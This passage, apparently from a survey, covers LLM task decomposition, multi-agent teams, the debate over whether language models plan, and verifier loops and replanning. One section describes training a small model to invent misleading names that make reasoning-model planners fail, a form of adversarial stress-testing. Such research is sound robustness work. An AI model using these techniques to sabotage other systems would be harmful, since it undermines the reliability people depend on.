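| Try again | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Reflexion | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

On the three benchmarks, the abstract reports gains of up to 28.3 percentage points over both ReAct and planning once, 27 points over planning once, and 33 points over ReAct. The gains over Reflexion, the second-best method in the table, were 14.1, 9 and 20 points. On WebShop, ADaPT's lead shrinks to 6 points when compared with LATS, a search-based method that scored 38%. These are still large improvements, and extra computation is unlikely to explain them because ADaPT made about as many model calls as "try again" and Reflexion.

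TextCraft suits ADaPT particularly well because its recipes already form a tree of subtasks. To make a beehive, for example, the agent first has to make planks and honeycomb. ADaPT raised the success rate from 26.9% to 78.2% on recipes two levels deep, and from 1.8% to 38.7% on recipes three levels deep.

ADaPT also depends on the executor's report of whether it succeeded. Prasad and colleagues found that these reports closely matched the true results in their three environments, but they warn that models' self-assessments may be less reliable elsewhere. ADaPT also cannot undo a failed attempt, which would be a problem if the executor had bought the wrong product, though not if it had only opened a few cupboards.

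### A tree of subgoals

Some goals are too vague to split into a list of things to finish. An instruction to make the most money at an auction, for example, doesn't say which items to bid on, and the best answer changes with the remaining budget. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SelfGoal*, had the agent build a tree of subgoals and extend it during the game. The main goal is at the root. The agent takes a first action, and the model uses the result to write the first subgoals. After that, each turn has the same stages:

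1. The model reads the current situation and picks the most useful subgoals from the ends of the branches.
2. The program adds them to the prompt as guidelines, and the agent acts.
3. The model breaks the chosen subgoals into more specific ones, based on what has just happened.
4. The program adds a new subgoal to the tree only if its wording differs enough from those already there. After several rounds without additions, the tree stops growing.

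"Watch for bargains" is a typical subgoal. Unlike the subtasks in ADaPT, it is advice the agent can follow for as long as it is useful, so no program checks whether the agent has completed it.

Yang and colleagues compared SelfGoal with ReAct, ADaPT, Reflexion and a method that collects lessons from experience. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo, in four games: an auction, a negotiation, a guessing game and a public goods game. SelfGoal had the best score in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and game, but some of its leads were tiny. In the auction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 39.02 with SelfGoal and 38.98 with the next-best method.

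SelfGoal produced some of its clearest improvements in the public goods game. Five players decide how many tokens to put into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. Each token returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. GPT-4 Turbo's average contribution score, where lower is better, was 19.55 with ReAct, 16.70 with ADaPT and 11.95 with SelfGoal.

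ADaPT did worse than plain ReAct for six of the seven models in the guessing game, where players each choose a number and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. There is only one choice to make, so splitting the task may have hindered the models.

### What splitting can gain

A long task gives the agent many chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes a task of s steps with probability p^s. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

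Splitting the task doesn't change this by itself. A block of five steps succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, and four such blocks in a row again succeed about 36% of the time. The benefit comes from checking each block and repeating it if it failed. With blocks of m steps and up to r attempts at each, the chance of finishing is

P = (1 − (1 − p^m)^r)^(s/m).

For four blocks of five steps, with one retry each, this gives (1 − 0.226²)⁴ ≈ 81%.

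| How the agent does the 20 steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One attempt at the whole task | 36% |
| Two attempts at the whole task | 59% |
| Four blocks, each with one retry | 81% |
| Twenty single steps, each with one retry | 95% |

Retrying smaller blocks also wastes less work. If the agent notices a failure only at the end of an attempt, allowing up to two attempts at the whole task takes about 33 steps on average, while allowing up to two at each of the four blocks takes fewer than 25.

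The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the checker is perfect and that the agent can undo a failed block. Any of these assumptions can be false in practice. A block that fails because the model lacks a fact it needs will fail again on the second attempt. If the checker misses one failed block in five, the 81% falls to about 70%. And if a failed block has deleted the only copy of a file, the agent can't restore it.

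It also assumes that splitting the task doesn't change how reliable each step is. Steps may become more reliable because the model has less text to process, or less reliable because it no longer has information it needs. If the split lowered the success rate per step from 95% to 90%, all four blocks would succeed only 48% of the time, and the agent would do better to keep the task whole and try it twice.

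### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme test of this idea. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one error per 1,000 moves would make about a thousand errors.

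The MAKER system makes every move a separate subtask. The model receives the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The program then passes this position to a new call, which does not include the earlier history.

For each move, the program collects several answers and accepts one when it has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

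1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a two-vote lead at each step gives about a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and a three-vote lead raises that to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. The cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves each call had to produce, because independent answers would rarely agree on a long sequence.

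The program also discards answers that are too long or wrongly formatted. In early tests, these often reflected confused reasoning, and roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong. Using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and requiring a lead of three votes, the system solved the puzzle without an error.

Errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 votes to decide, far more than any other. In the printed wrong answers, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. The right answer won, but if the model had misread the list more often than not, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

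In Meyerson and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiment, people supplied nearly all of the decomposition. The researchers decided in advance that each step would be one move, and every prompt contained a complete rule for choosing it. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The model only had to apply this rule and update the position. The researchers supplied the rule to separate carrying out a strategy from inventing one, and they note that models often produce the same rule when asked. A few lines of code can also solve the puzzle. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that small, checked steps can make execution very reliable, but it shows almost nothing about whether a model can find those steps.

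In a smaller experiment, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied large numbers by splitting each problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the results, and then splitting those again. Other calls to the model voted on the proposed splits and answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, multiplication has a well-known decomposition, and every answer is either right or wrong. It is much less clear how to vote on ways to split up a research project, because good proposals may have little in common.

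### What splitting costs

The most visible drawback of splitting a task is extra computation. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with five ways of splitting tasks and with direct answering. One task was to write a story that included the answers to five trivia questions. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 49.6% and a separate planner and executor scored 62.5%, but the planner and executor used more than ten times as many tokens as any single-call method. A version that recorded which subtasks depended on which, so that independent ones could run in parallel, scored 64.3% and generally used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods.

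The benefit varied a great deal with the task:

| Task | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | Planner and executor | With dependencies recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 93.5% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 50.1% | 44.7% | 52.1% | 48.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2% | 89.9% | 82.5% | 84.3% |
| Story with five trivia answers | 49.6% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Questions across documents (HotpotQA) | 63.2% | 53.3% | 63.0% | 65.2% |

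The trivia story suits splitting because the model can look for each answer without knowing the others. The steps of a maths problem usually depend on earlier ones, and a single response keeps them all in context. If a single response already succeeds with little computation, a planner uses more of it and adds another source of errors.

A good split is also of limited use if the model executing the subtasks is weak. Liu and colleagues combined small, medium and large versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, as planner and executor on MATH. A larger executor improved the results much more than a larger planner. ADaPT showed a similar effect on a set of practice tasks from ALFWorld. With GPT-3.5 as planner, the success rate was 58.3% when GPT-3.5 was also the executor and 43.3% when the executor was the weaker LLaMA-2-70B. In the 2022 GSM8K result, the right subproblems were nearly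 all the model needed, probably because the individual sums were easy. Because a final score combines the effects of planning and execution, *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) evaluates planning, execution and replanning separately.

Splitting a task also removes context. This was an advantage in the Towers of Hanoi, where the model needed only the current position and the previous move. Few tasks can be split into parts that need so little context. A programmer who changes one file may need to know why a colleague rejected the obvious solution last week, and a short description of the subtask is unlikely to include that. Someone has to decide what information each subtask requires, and this may become clear only after the work has started.

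### Dividing the work among several agents

This overhead is higher when each subtask goes to a different agent, because agents have to exchange messages to share what they know. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total number of turns, so a team could not outperform a single agent just by taking more turns.

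There were four team designs. Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the problem with one another. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion among the agents.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
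|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
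| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Relative changes in performance ranged from an 80.8% improvement in financial analysis to a 70% decline on PlanCraft. The average over all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, so adding agents brought no general benefit.

Individual runs help explain the difference. A question about a company merger splits into news, official filings and the effects on the business, and three agents can research these at the same time. A single agent had to research them in turn and covered less. In PlanCraft, by contrast, one agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into the grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The recipe took a single look-up, and every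 agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed. The other two used up turns and tokens on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve while the overhead of messages stays the same. But the threshold is only a rough guide, because teams still gained a little on WorkBench, where a single agent solved 62.9%, and gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where it solved 34.4%. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified had only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little. The full statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in scores on data it had not been fitted to, but it correctly predicted the best design in 87% of new cases.

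Giving teams and single agents the same total number of turns makes the comparison fair, but it also puts teams at a disadvantage. A user who cares more about the result than the cost can give each agent as many turns as a single agent would have had. Even then, extra agents can repeat one another's work. In the teams Kim and colleagues measured, 41% to 50% of the subtasks had more than one agent working on them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agent teams in web development, also lists redundant output and rising coordination overhead among researchers' explanations for the limits of larger teams.

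## Whether language models plan or recall

Splitting a task does not remove the need to plan, because the actions within each part must still be done in an order that works. From 2022 onwards, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which built PlanBench, argued that language models could not find such an order on their own, and that models that seemed to plan were recalling patterns from their training text. The models of the time failed the group's tests badly. Models from 2025 and 2026 do much better on similar tests, which weakens some steps of the argument more than others.

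### The argument from changed names

The sceptics' main evidence came from renaming everything in a planning problem. They reasoned as follows:

1. A planner works from the logic of a problem, so its success does not depend on what the actions and objects are called.
2. When the names change and the logic stays the same, language models' success collapses.
3. So the models were matching remembered patterns, not planning.

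Obfuscated Blocksworld is the standard test. In its deceptive version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", and a block "craves" the block beneath it. The action that stacks one block on another then looks like this:

```
(:action overcome
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (pain ?x) (province ?y))
  :effect (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony)
               (not (pain ?x)) (not (province ?y))))
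```

This is the same stack action as before with different names, and a classical planner handles it equally well. Another version uses random strings such as "wio5amhq7814n006" as names. Drew McDermott introduced renamed domains at the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners did not rely on knowledge of particular domains.

In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on both versions and on ordinary Blocksworld and Logistics. The table shows how many problems GPT-4 solved from prompts in English. For the last column, the example in the prompt also listed the state before and after each action.

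| Domain | One example | No example | Example with states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600 problems) | 206 | 210 | 214 |
| Logistics (200) | 28 | 15 | not tested |
| Blocksworld, deceptive names (600) | 16 | 1 | 53 |
| Blocksworld, random names (600) | 11 | 0 | not tested |

GPT-4 did far better on ordinary Blocksworld than any other model in the study. With one example in the prompt, it solved 34.3% of the problems (206 of 600), but its average across the domains was about 12%. Of 50 people who each received one of the 600 problems, 39 (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

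Other results from the study suggested that the models weren't working from the logic. GPT-3 solved only 122 of the 600 problems, even after further training on 1,000 solved ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also rechecked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under lenient rules that ignored every precondition and let no action make a fact false. About 39% of the plans still failed. Under those rules, a plan fails only if some goal condition is false at the start and no action in the plan makes it true, so reordering the actions in these plans could not have fixed them.

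The group later gave GPT-4 a glossary that explained what each deceptive name meant. If GPT-4 could both translate the names and plan, it should have scored close to its usual 34%, but it scored only 10%.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, criticised both sides of the debate. Optimists had trained models on planning problems and then tested them on very similar ones, where recalling pieces of old plans might be enough. Sceptics had counted only completely valid plans, which hid partial improvement. Huang and colleagues trained a model on plans of 3 to 16 actions and tested it on plans of 17 to 32 actions, new domains and obfuscated domains. Training on example plans alone did not produce robust planning, as the sceptics would have predicted. When the model wrote out intermediate steps, more of its plans were executable, but no more were valid. Reinforcement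 learning, which rewards a model for good results, did best, and on the longer problems it increased the share of both executable and valid plans. Companies were already using reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to train reasoning models.

### A partial recovery in 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it within about a week in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. Llama 3.1 405B, the best earlier model on ordinary Blocksworld, had solved 62.6% of the problems. On the deceptive version, no earlier model had reached 5% with a plain prompt (one without a glossary or an example that listed the states).

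| Blocksworld version | o1-preview | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Deceptive names | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Random names | 37.3% | 111 seconds |

Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in all three versions in about a quarter of a second each.

o1-preview could solve many problems without helpful names, but it still lost more than half its score when the names were random. It also struggled with larger problems, solving only 23.6% of 110 problems that had ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions each. In one printed answer, the tower from top to bottom is D, B, F, E, C, A. The model moves D to the table, then lifts B and stacks it on C, although E is still on top of C. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a limit on the number of reasoning tokens lowered the scores.

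The group changed its description of the models as a result. It still called earlier language models "approximate retrievers", but thought OpenAI had trained o1 to be an approximate reasoner. From then on, the claim that models only recall applied mainly to models without this kind of training.

### Frontier models against classical planners

PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems could no longer separate the best models. Corrêa and colleagues used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so that models were unlikely to have seen the tasks in training. Each prompt contained the domain and task in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains. Models had one attempt per task and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked their plans. The researchers then repeated the experiment with all names replaced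 by random strings. They also ran three classical planners for comparison, including the long-established LAMA.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 155 | 146 | 94% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 | 94% |

The best of the three planners solved 234 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than that with ordinary names and only slightly fewer, 231, with random ones. Earlier, on PlanBench's much easier Blocksworld problems, GPT-4's score with random names was about 5% of its score with ordinary names, and o1-preview's was 38%.

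The totals hide large differences between domains. These are the results from the first round of the study, in 2025, with 45 tasks in each domain:

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
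| Floortile (painting patterns on a floor) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic (taking passengers to their floors in a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images on a planet) | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate) | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport (delivering packages by road) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |

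GPT-5 matched LAMA's total of 204 mainly because of its strong results on Childsnack and Spanner. It was behind LAMA on five of the eight domains, and furthest behind on Rovers. In the 2026 revision, which includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models were still weak on Rovers and Sokoban.

In four domains, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more tasks after the renaming. Random names are unlikely to make a task easier, so the gains may be due to chance, which has a large effect when each of 45 tasks is attempted only once. They may also have come from the model reasoning for much longer when the names were random. Either way, the difference of 14 tasks between Gemini 3.1 Pro's two totals is not strong evidence that the model depends on names.

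### How much of the argument survives

Requiring a model to ignore names, as a classical planner does, is a demanding test of whether it plans, because names carry information. "Pick up", for example, suggests that the hand must be empty, which leaves a reader less to work out. People would probably also do worse with obfuscated names such as "craves", though the participants in the 2023 study saw only the ordinary version. Extra reasoning seems to make up for some of the missing information. Gemini 2.5 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks it solved, and o1-preview took more than twice as long with random names. A drop in performance therefore shows that names help a model, which is compatible with planning. GPT-4's near-total failure is much harder to explain this way.

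Obfuscating names still makes performance collapse in some models, but not all. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance did not collapse, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash's in the tests by La Malfa and colleagues described earlier. In the same tests, GPT-5.4's score without a planner fell from 49.3% on ordinary Logistics problems to 7.3% on obfuscated ones. It also did badly on Depots, where the names were ordinary, so sensitivity to names can't be its only problem.

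An older model's performance declined gradually as more names were replaced. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, on different versions of the same 40 Blocksworld problems. The model solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. The sample is small and the problems were easy enough to solve with a short exhaustive search, so the 40% doesn't mean that Qwen was a better planner than GPT-4.

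It also matters who chooses the names. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. It proposed a set of names, a reasoning model attempted the renamed problem, and the small model received a higher reward if the resulting plan failed. A solver confirmed that each problem still had a solution. The researchers then tried the names on two reasoning models from 2025:

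| Task | Model | Original names | Random English words | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The failures are striking because the tasks are simple. The misleading names are the worst case, since training selected them for causing failure, but random English words also hurt both models' performance considerably in Blocksworld.

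Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek R1 what each misleading name probably meant. It recovered most of the original meanings, even in versions where its plans had failed, and it planned well once they rewrote the task with its translations. GPT-4, by contrast, had done poorly even when given the glossary. R1 could decode the names and plan separately, but it often failed to do both at once. This looks less like an inability to plan than a failure to use meanings it could work out, and asking for a translation first is a simple remedy.

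Recognition of familiar domains can't fully explain models' good results on obfuscated tasks. A model might recognise Blocksworld from the pattern of its preconditions and effects, translate the names back, and then recall what it knows about Blocksworld. Corrêa and colleagues found that models did recognise some obfuscated domains from their structure, but that performance also held up in domains the models did not recognise.

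The models also could not have recalled complete plans, because the tasks were new and some of the valid plans had more than 500 actions. However, they may have recalled general methods. Any Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, and a model could have learned this from a textbook. It would still have to apply the method to hundreds of blocks while keeping track of where each one is. Whether that counts as planning depends partly on the definition, since people also rely on learned methods.

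Sokoban has no such simple method, because the player can't pull a box back out of a corner, and models do worse than planners there. This fits the idea that models depend on familiar methods. The Rovers results fit it less well, because GPT-5 was further behind LAMA on Rovers than on Sokoban, even though a rover can mostly do one job after another.

### Long answers and "The Illusion of Thinking"

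A model may fail a long problem because it has not found a method, because it made a slip while applying one, or because it ran out of room to write the answer, and a wrong answer alone does not show which. This distinction was central to the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi passed a certain size. Alex Lawsen objected in a reply that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits.

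The objection is right for large puzzles but not for small ones. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes perhaps ten tokens to write. A reasoning model can easily produce the roughly 2,500 tokens needed for 8 disks or the 10,000 needed for 10. With 15 disks the answer takes more than 300,000 tokens, and few models in 2025 could write that much in one response. A failure at 15 disks is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't know the method, but a failure at 8 disks needs an explanation other than output length.

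Slips are a likely cause of failure, because small error rates compound over a long task. Even at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 500 steps right is below 1%, so the models that wrote valid plans of that length must have been far more accurate on each action. Miconic probably shows the same effect. The method is obvious, since the lift can take each passenger in turn, but the plans can run to more than 1,400 actions. LAMA solved all 45 tasks and GPT-5 solved 35.

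Later results also count against the claim that language models generally cannot solve such puzzles. La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, Towers of Hanoi problems of increasing size. It solved 73% of them on its own and 91% with their PDDL system. In the million-move experiment described earlier, an even weaker model completed the 20-disk puzzle when it received the rule and had to produce only one move per call.

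### Cost, guarantees and shortest plans

A model that solves as many tasks as a planner may still be a poor replacement for one, because it can cost more to run and need more hardware. In 2024, o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 small Blocksworld problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and practically nothing for Fast Downward on a personal computer. Prices have since fallen. Corrêa and colleagues' 2025 experiments, on much harder tasks, cost about $100 in total for GPT-5 and $9 for DeepSeek R1. The models still need far more hardware than planners. R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics memory, over a hundred times the memory limit for the planners.

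Cost matters less when somebody would otherwise have to write the PDDL file by hand, or when a single plan is worth a lot. The lack of a guarantee is harder to make up for. For example, a security analyst may want to show that no sequence of actions lets an intruder reach a server, but a model's failure to find such a sequence does not prove that none exists.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether o1-preview could recognise impossible goals by adding a condition to each of 100 Blocksworld problems that made it unsolvable. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the rest. When the names in the problems were replaced with random ones, it recognised only 16% and also declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested also rarely recognised impossible goals, but they almost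 never gave up on solvable ones. Some of o1-preview's explanations were inventive, such as one that counted block A as being on C because A was on B and B was on C.

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so their comparison with planners also doesn't show whether models can find the shortest one. In Blocksworld, the method of first putting every block on the table quickly gives a valid plan for a problem of any size, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems. VAL can confirm that a plan works and count its steps, but it can't rule out a shorter plan. An optimal planner can, but it usually has to search much more than one that accepts any valid plan, so it solves fewer large tasks.

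### Pairing models with verifiers

Kambhampati's group still saw a use for language models in planning. It proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests plans and a sound external verifier checks them. If a plan fails, the verifier reports the fault, such as an action whose preconditions aren't met, and a program adds the report to the next prompt. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a plan or the attempts run out. If the verifier has a correct model of the domain and the goal, the system never returns an invalid plan, but it may return no plan at all.

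An early version worked well with GPT-4. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL on 50 problems it had got wrong in each domain. It then solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems and 35 of the Logistics problems, after fewer than four rounds on average. If those 50 Blocksworld problems were typical of its failures, feedback would have raised its overall Blocksworld score from 34% to about 88%. With deceptive names, however, it solved only 5 of 50, which suggests that feedback helped GPT-4 correct nearly right plans but did not give it an understanding of the domain.

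Newer models still benefit unevenly from feedback. In Obadinma and Zhu's experiments, allowing up to three attempts with a verifier raised DeepSeek R1's success rate from 33% to 76% on Blocksworld with misleading names, but only from 14% to 27% on the door task. The same procedure hardly improved o4-mini's results on Blocksworld.

LLM-Modulo was originally proposed because models could not plan by themselves. That reason has weakened, but a verifier is still useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without the verifier VAL, a user would have had no reliable way to tell those answers from the 245 valid plans. Because VAL rejects bad plans automatically, a user could also have the model retry the failed tasks, which the single-attempt comparison did not allow.

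A planner can also take over part of the search. Valmeekam and colleagues passed GPT-4's flawed Blocksworld plans to LPG, a planner that repairs a plan step by step. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from nothing and 20.1 from a random plan. When the problems used deceptive names, starting from GPT-4's plans gave LPG no advantage over starting from nothing.

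La Malfa and colleagues' PDDL system leaves the whole search to a planner, and this helped the weaker models most. On Floortile, GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 43.7% and GPT-5-mini's from 26.0% to 68.7%. On Childsnack, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0% to 34.0%, but GPT-4o's stayed at 0%.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp instead asked language models to write heuristics for a planner as Python code. A poor heuristic can slow or misdirect the planner's search, but it can't make an invalid plan count as valid, because the planner still applies each action according to its preconditions and effects. The planner can reuse the code for every task in the domain, including tasks larger than any the model has seen, without calling the model again.

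## Revising a plan after an unexpected change

A valid plan can stop working halfway through if the world changes unexpectedly, for example because someone moves a block. VAL and similar programs check a plan only from the initial state in the problem file, so passing their check is little evidence that the rest of the plan will still work after such a change. Replanning means solving a new problem that starts from the current state. Suppose the original problem was ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the set of rules, I is the initial state and G is the goal. If the world is now in state s′, the new problem is ⟨D, s′, G⟩. The goal stays the same, and the rules usually do too.

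### Five steps

Writing a new plan is only one part of the job. In full, the agent has to:

1. notice that the world differs from what the plan assumed
2. find the cause
3. decide whether the rest of the plan still works
4. repair the plan or replace it
5. verify that the new plan reaches the goal from the current state.

In the three-block problem, the six-action plan moves C from A to the table, then puts B on C and A on B. Suppose that after the third action, picking up B, someone takes B out of the hand and places it on A. The next action, stacking B on C, has two preconditions. C is still clear, but the hand no longer holds B, so the agent can't continue. One extra action rescues the rest of the plan:

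| Action | Preconditions, and where each comes from |
|---|---|
| Unstack B from A (new) | B is on A, B is clear, the hand is empty (all true after the change) |
| Stack B on C | The hand holds B (new action); C is clear (already true) |
| Pick up A | A is on the table (already true) and clear (new action); the hand is empty (B is on C) |
| Stack A on B | The hand holds A (previous action); B is clear (since stacking B on C) |

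Unstacking B restores the state from before the interruption, so the three old actions work unchanged. No shorter plan exists, because B and A must both move and each move takes two actions.

Even an inattentive agent would discover this change, because its next action would fail. Other changes cause no error. Suppose B is already on C and the hand is holding A when someone moves B to the table. The agent can still stack A on B, but the finished tower won't include C. The agent therefore has to simulate all the remaining actions from s′ and check the goal at the end to find out whether its plan still works. It can verify a new plan in the same way, provided it has observed s′ correctly.

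The cause of an unexpected change determines what the agent should revise. If a block is missing because a person took it, the agent only has to update its record of the state. If the gripper dropped the block because it was too heavy, the description of the pick-up action is wrong, and any plan that relies on it will fail again. If the agent misread a camera image, nothing has changed and the old plan is fine.

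### Repairing a plan or starting afresh

Adding one action to an existing plan is a simple case of plan repair, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) compared the worst-case complexity of reusing a plan with that of planning from scratch and found that reuse brings no provable gain in efficiency. A planner can't determine in advance how much of the old plan will be useful, and if none of it is, the planner still has to solve the whole problem.

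Nebel and Koehler also showed that repairing a plan can be strictly harder than planning from scratch if the planner has to preserve as much of the old plan as it can. When planning from scratch, it can stop at the first valid plan it finds, but here it must also make sure that no other valid plan keeps more of the old actions.

However, worst-case performance is a poor predictor of ordinary performance. In several experiments in the 1990s, planners that adapted old solutions were faster than planners that started from nothing. These results don't contradict the proof, because the faster planners weren't required to keep as much of the old solution as possible.

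Besides speed, another reason to repair a plan is to keep it similar to the old one. Maria Fox and colleagues argued in 2006 that this similarity, called plan stability, is valuable in itself. Other people may have ordered parts or booked rooms because of the old plan, and they have to check each changed action. Fox and colleagues measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. The repaired three-block plan differs from what was left of the original by one action. Their repair method, built on the LPG planner that Valmeekam and colleagues later used to correct GPT-4's flawed plans, produced more stable plans than replanning from scratch and could also produce them faster.

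### When to reconsider

An agent that reconsiders its plan after every action wastes effort when nothing has changed, but one that never reconsiders may continue with a plan that can no longer succeed. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this trade-off in 1991 in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. They varied how fast the world changed and how many steps an agent took before reconsidering its plan, from a single step for "cautious" agents to the whole plan for "bold" ones.

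Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent so much time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because bold ones kept heading for holes that no longer existed. A bold agent could avoid much of this wasted effort by dropping its plan as soon as its target disappeared.

A rough calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose a check costs c, a wasted action costs w, and each action carries a small probability q that a change ruins the plan. An agent that checks after every k actions pays c/k per action for checking. When a change does occur, it wastes about k/2 actions before the next check, which adds qwk/2 per action on average. The total is lowest when

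k = √(2c / (qw)).

If a check takes as much effort as an action and a change ruins the plan once every 50 actions, the agent should check every ten actions. If changes are four times as common, it should check every five. This calculation assumes that wasted actions do no further damage, so an agent whose mistakes are hard to undo should check more often.

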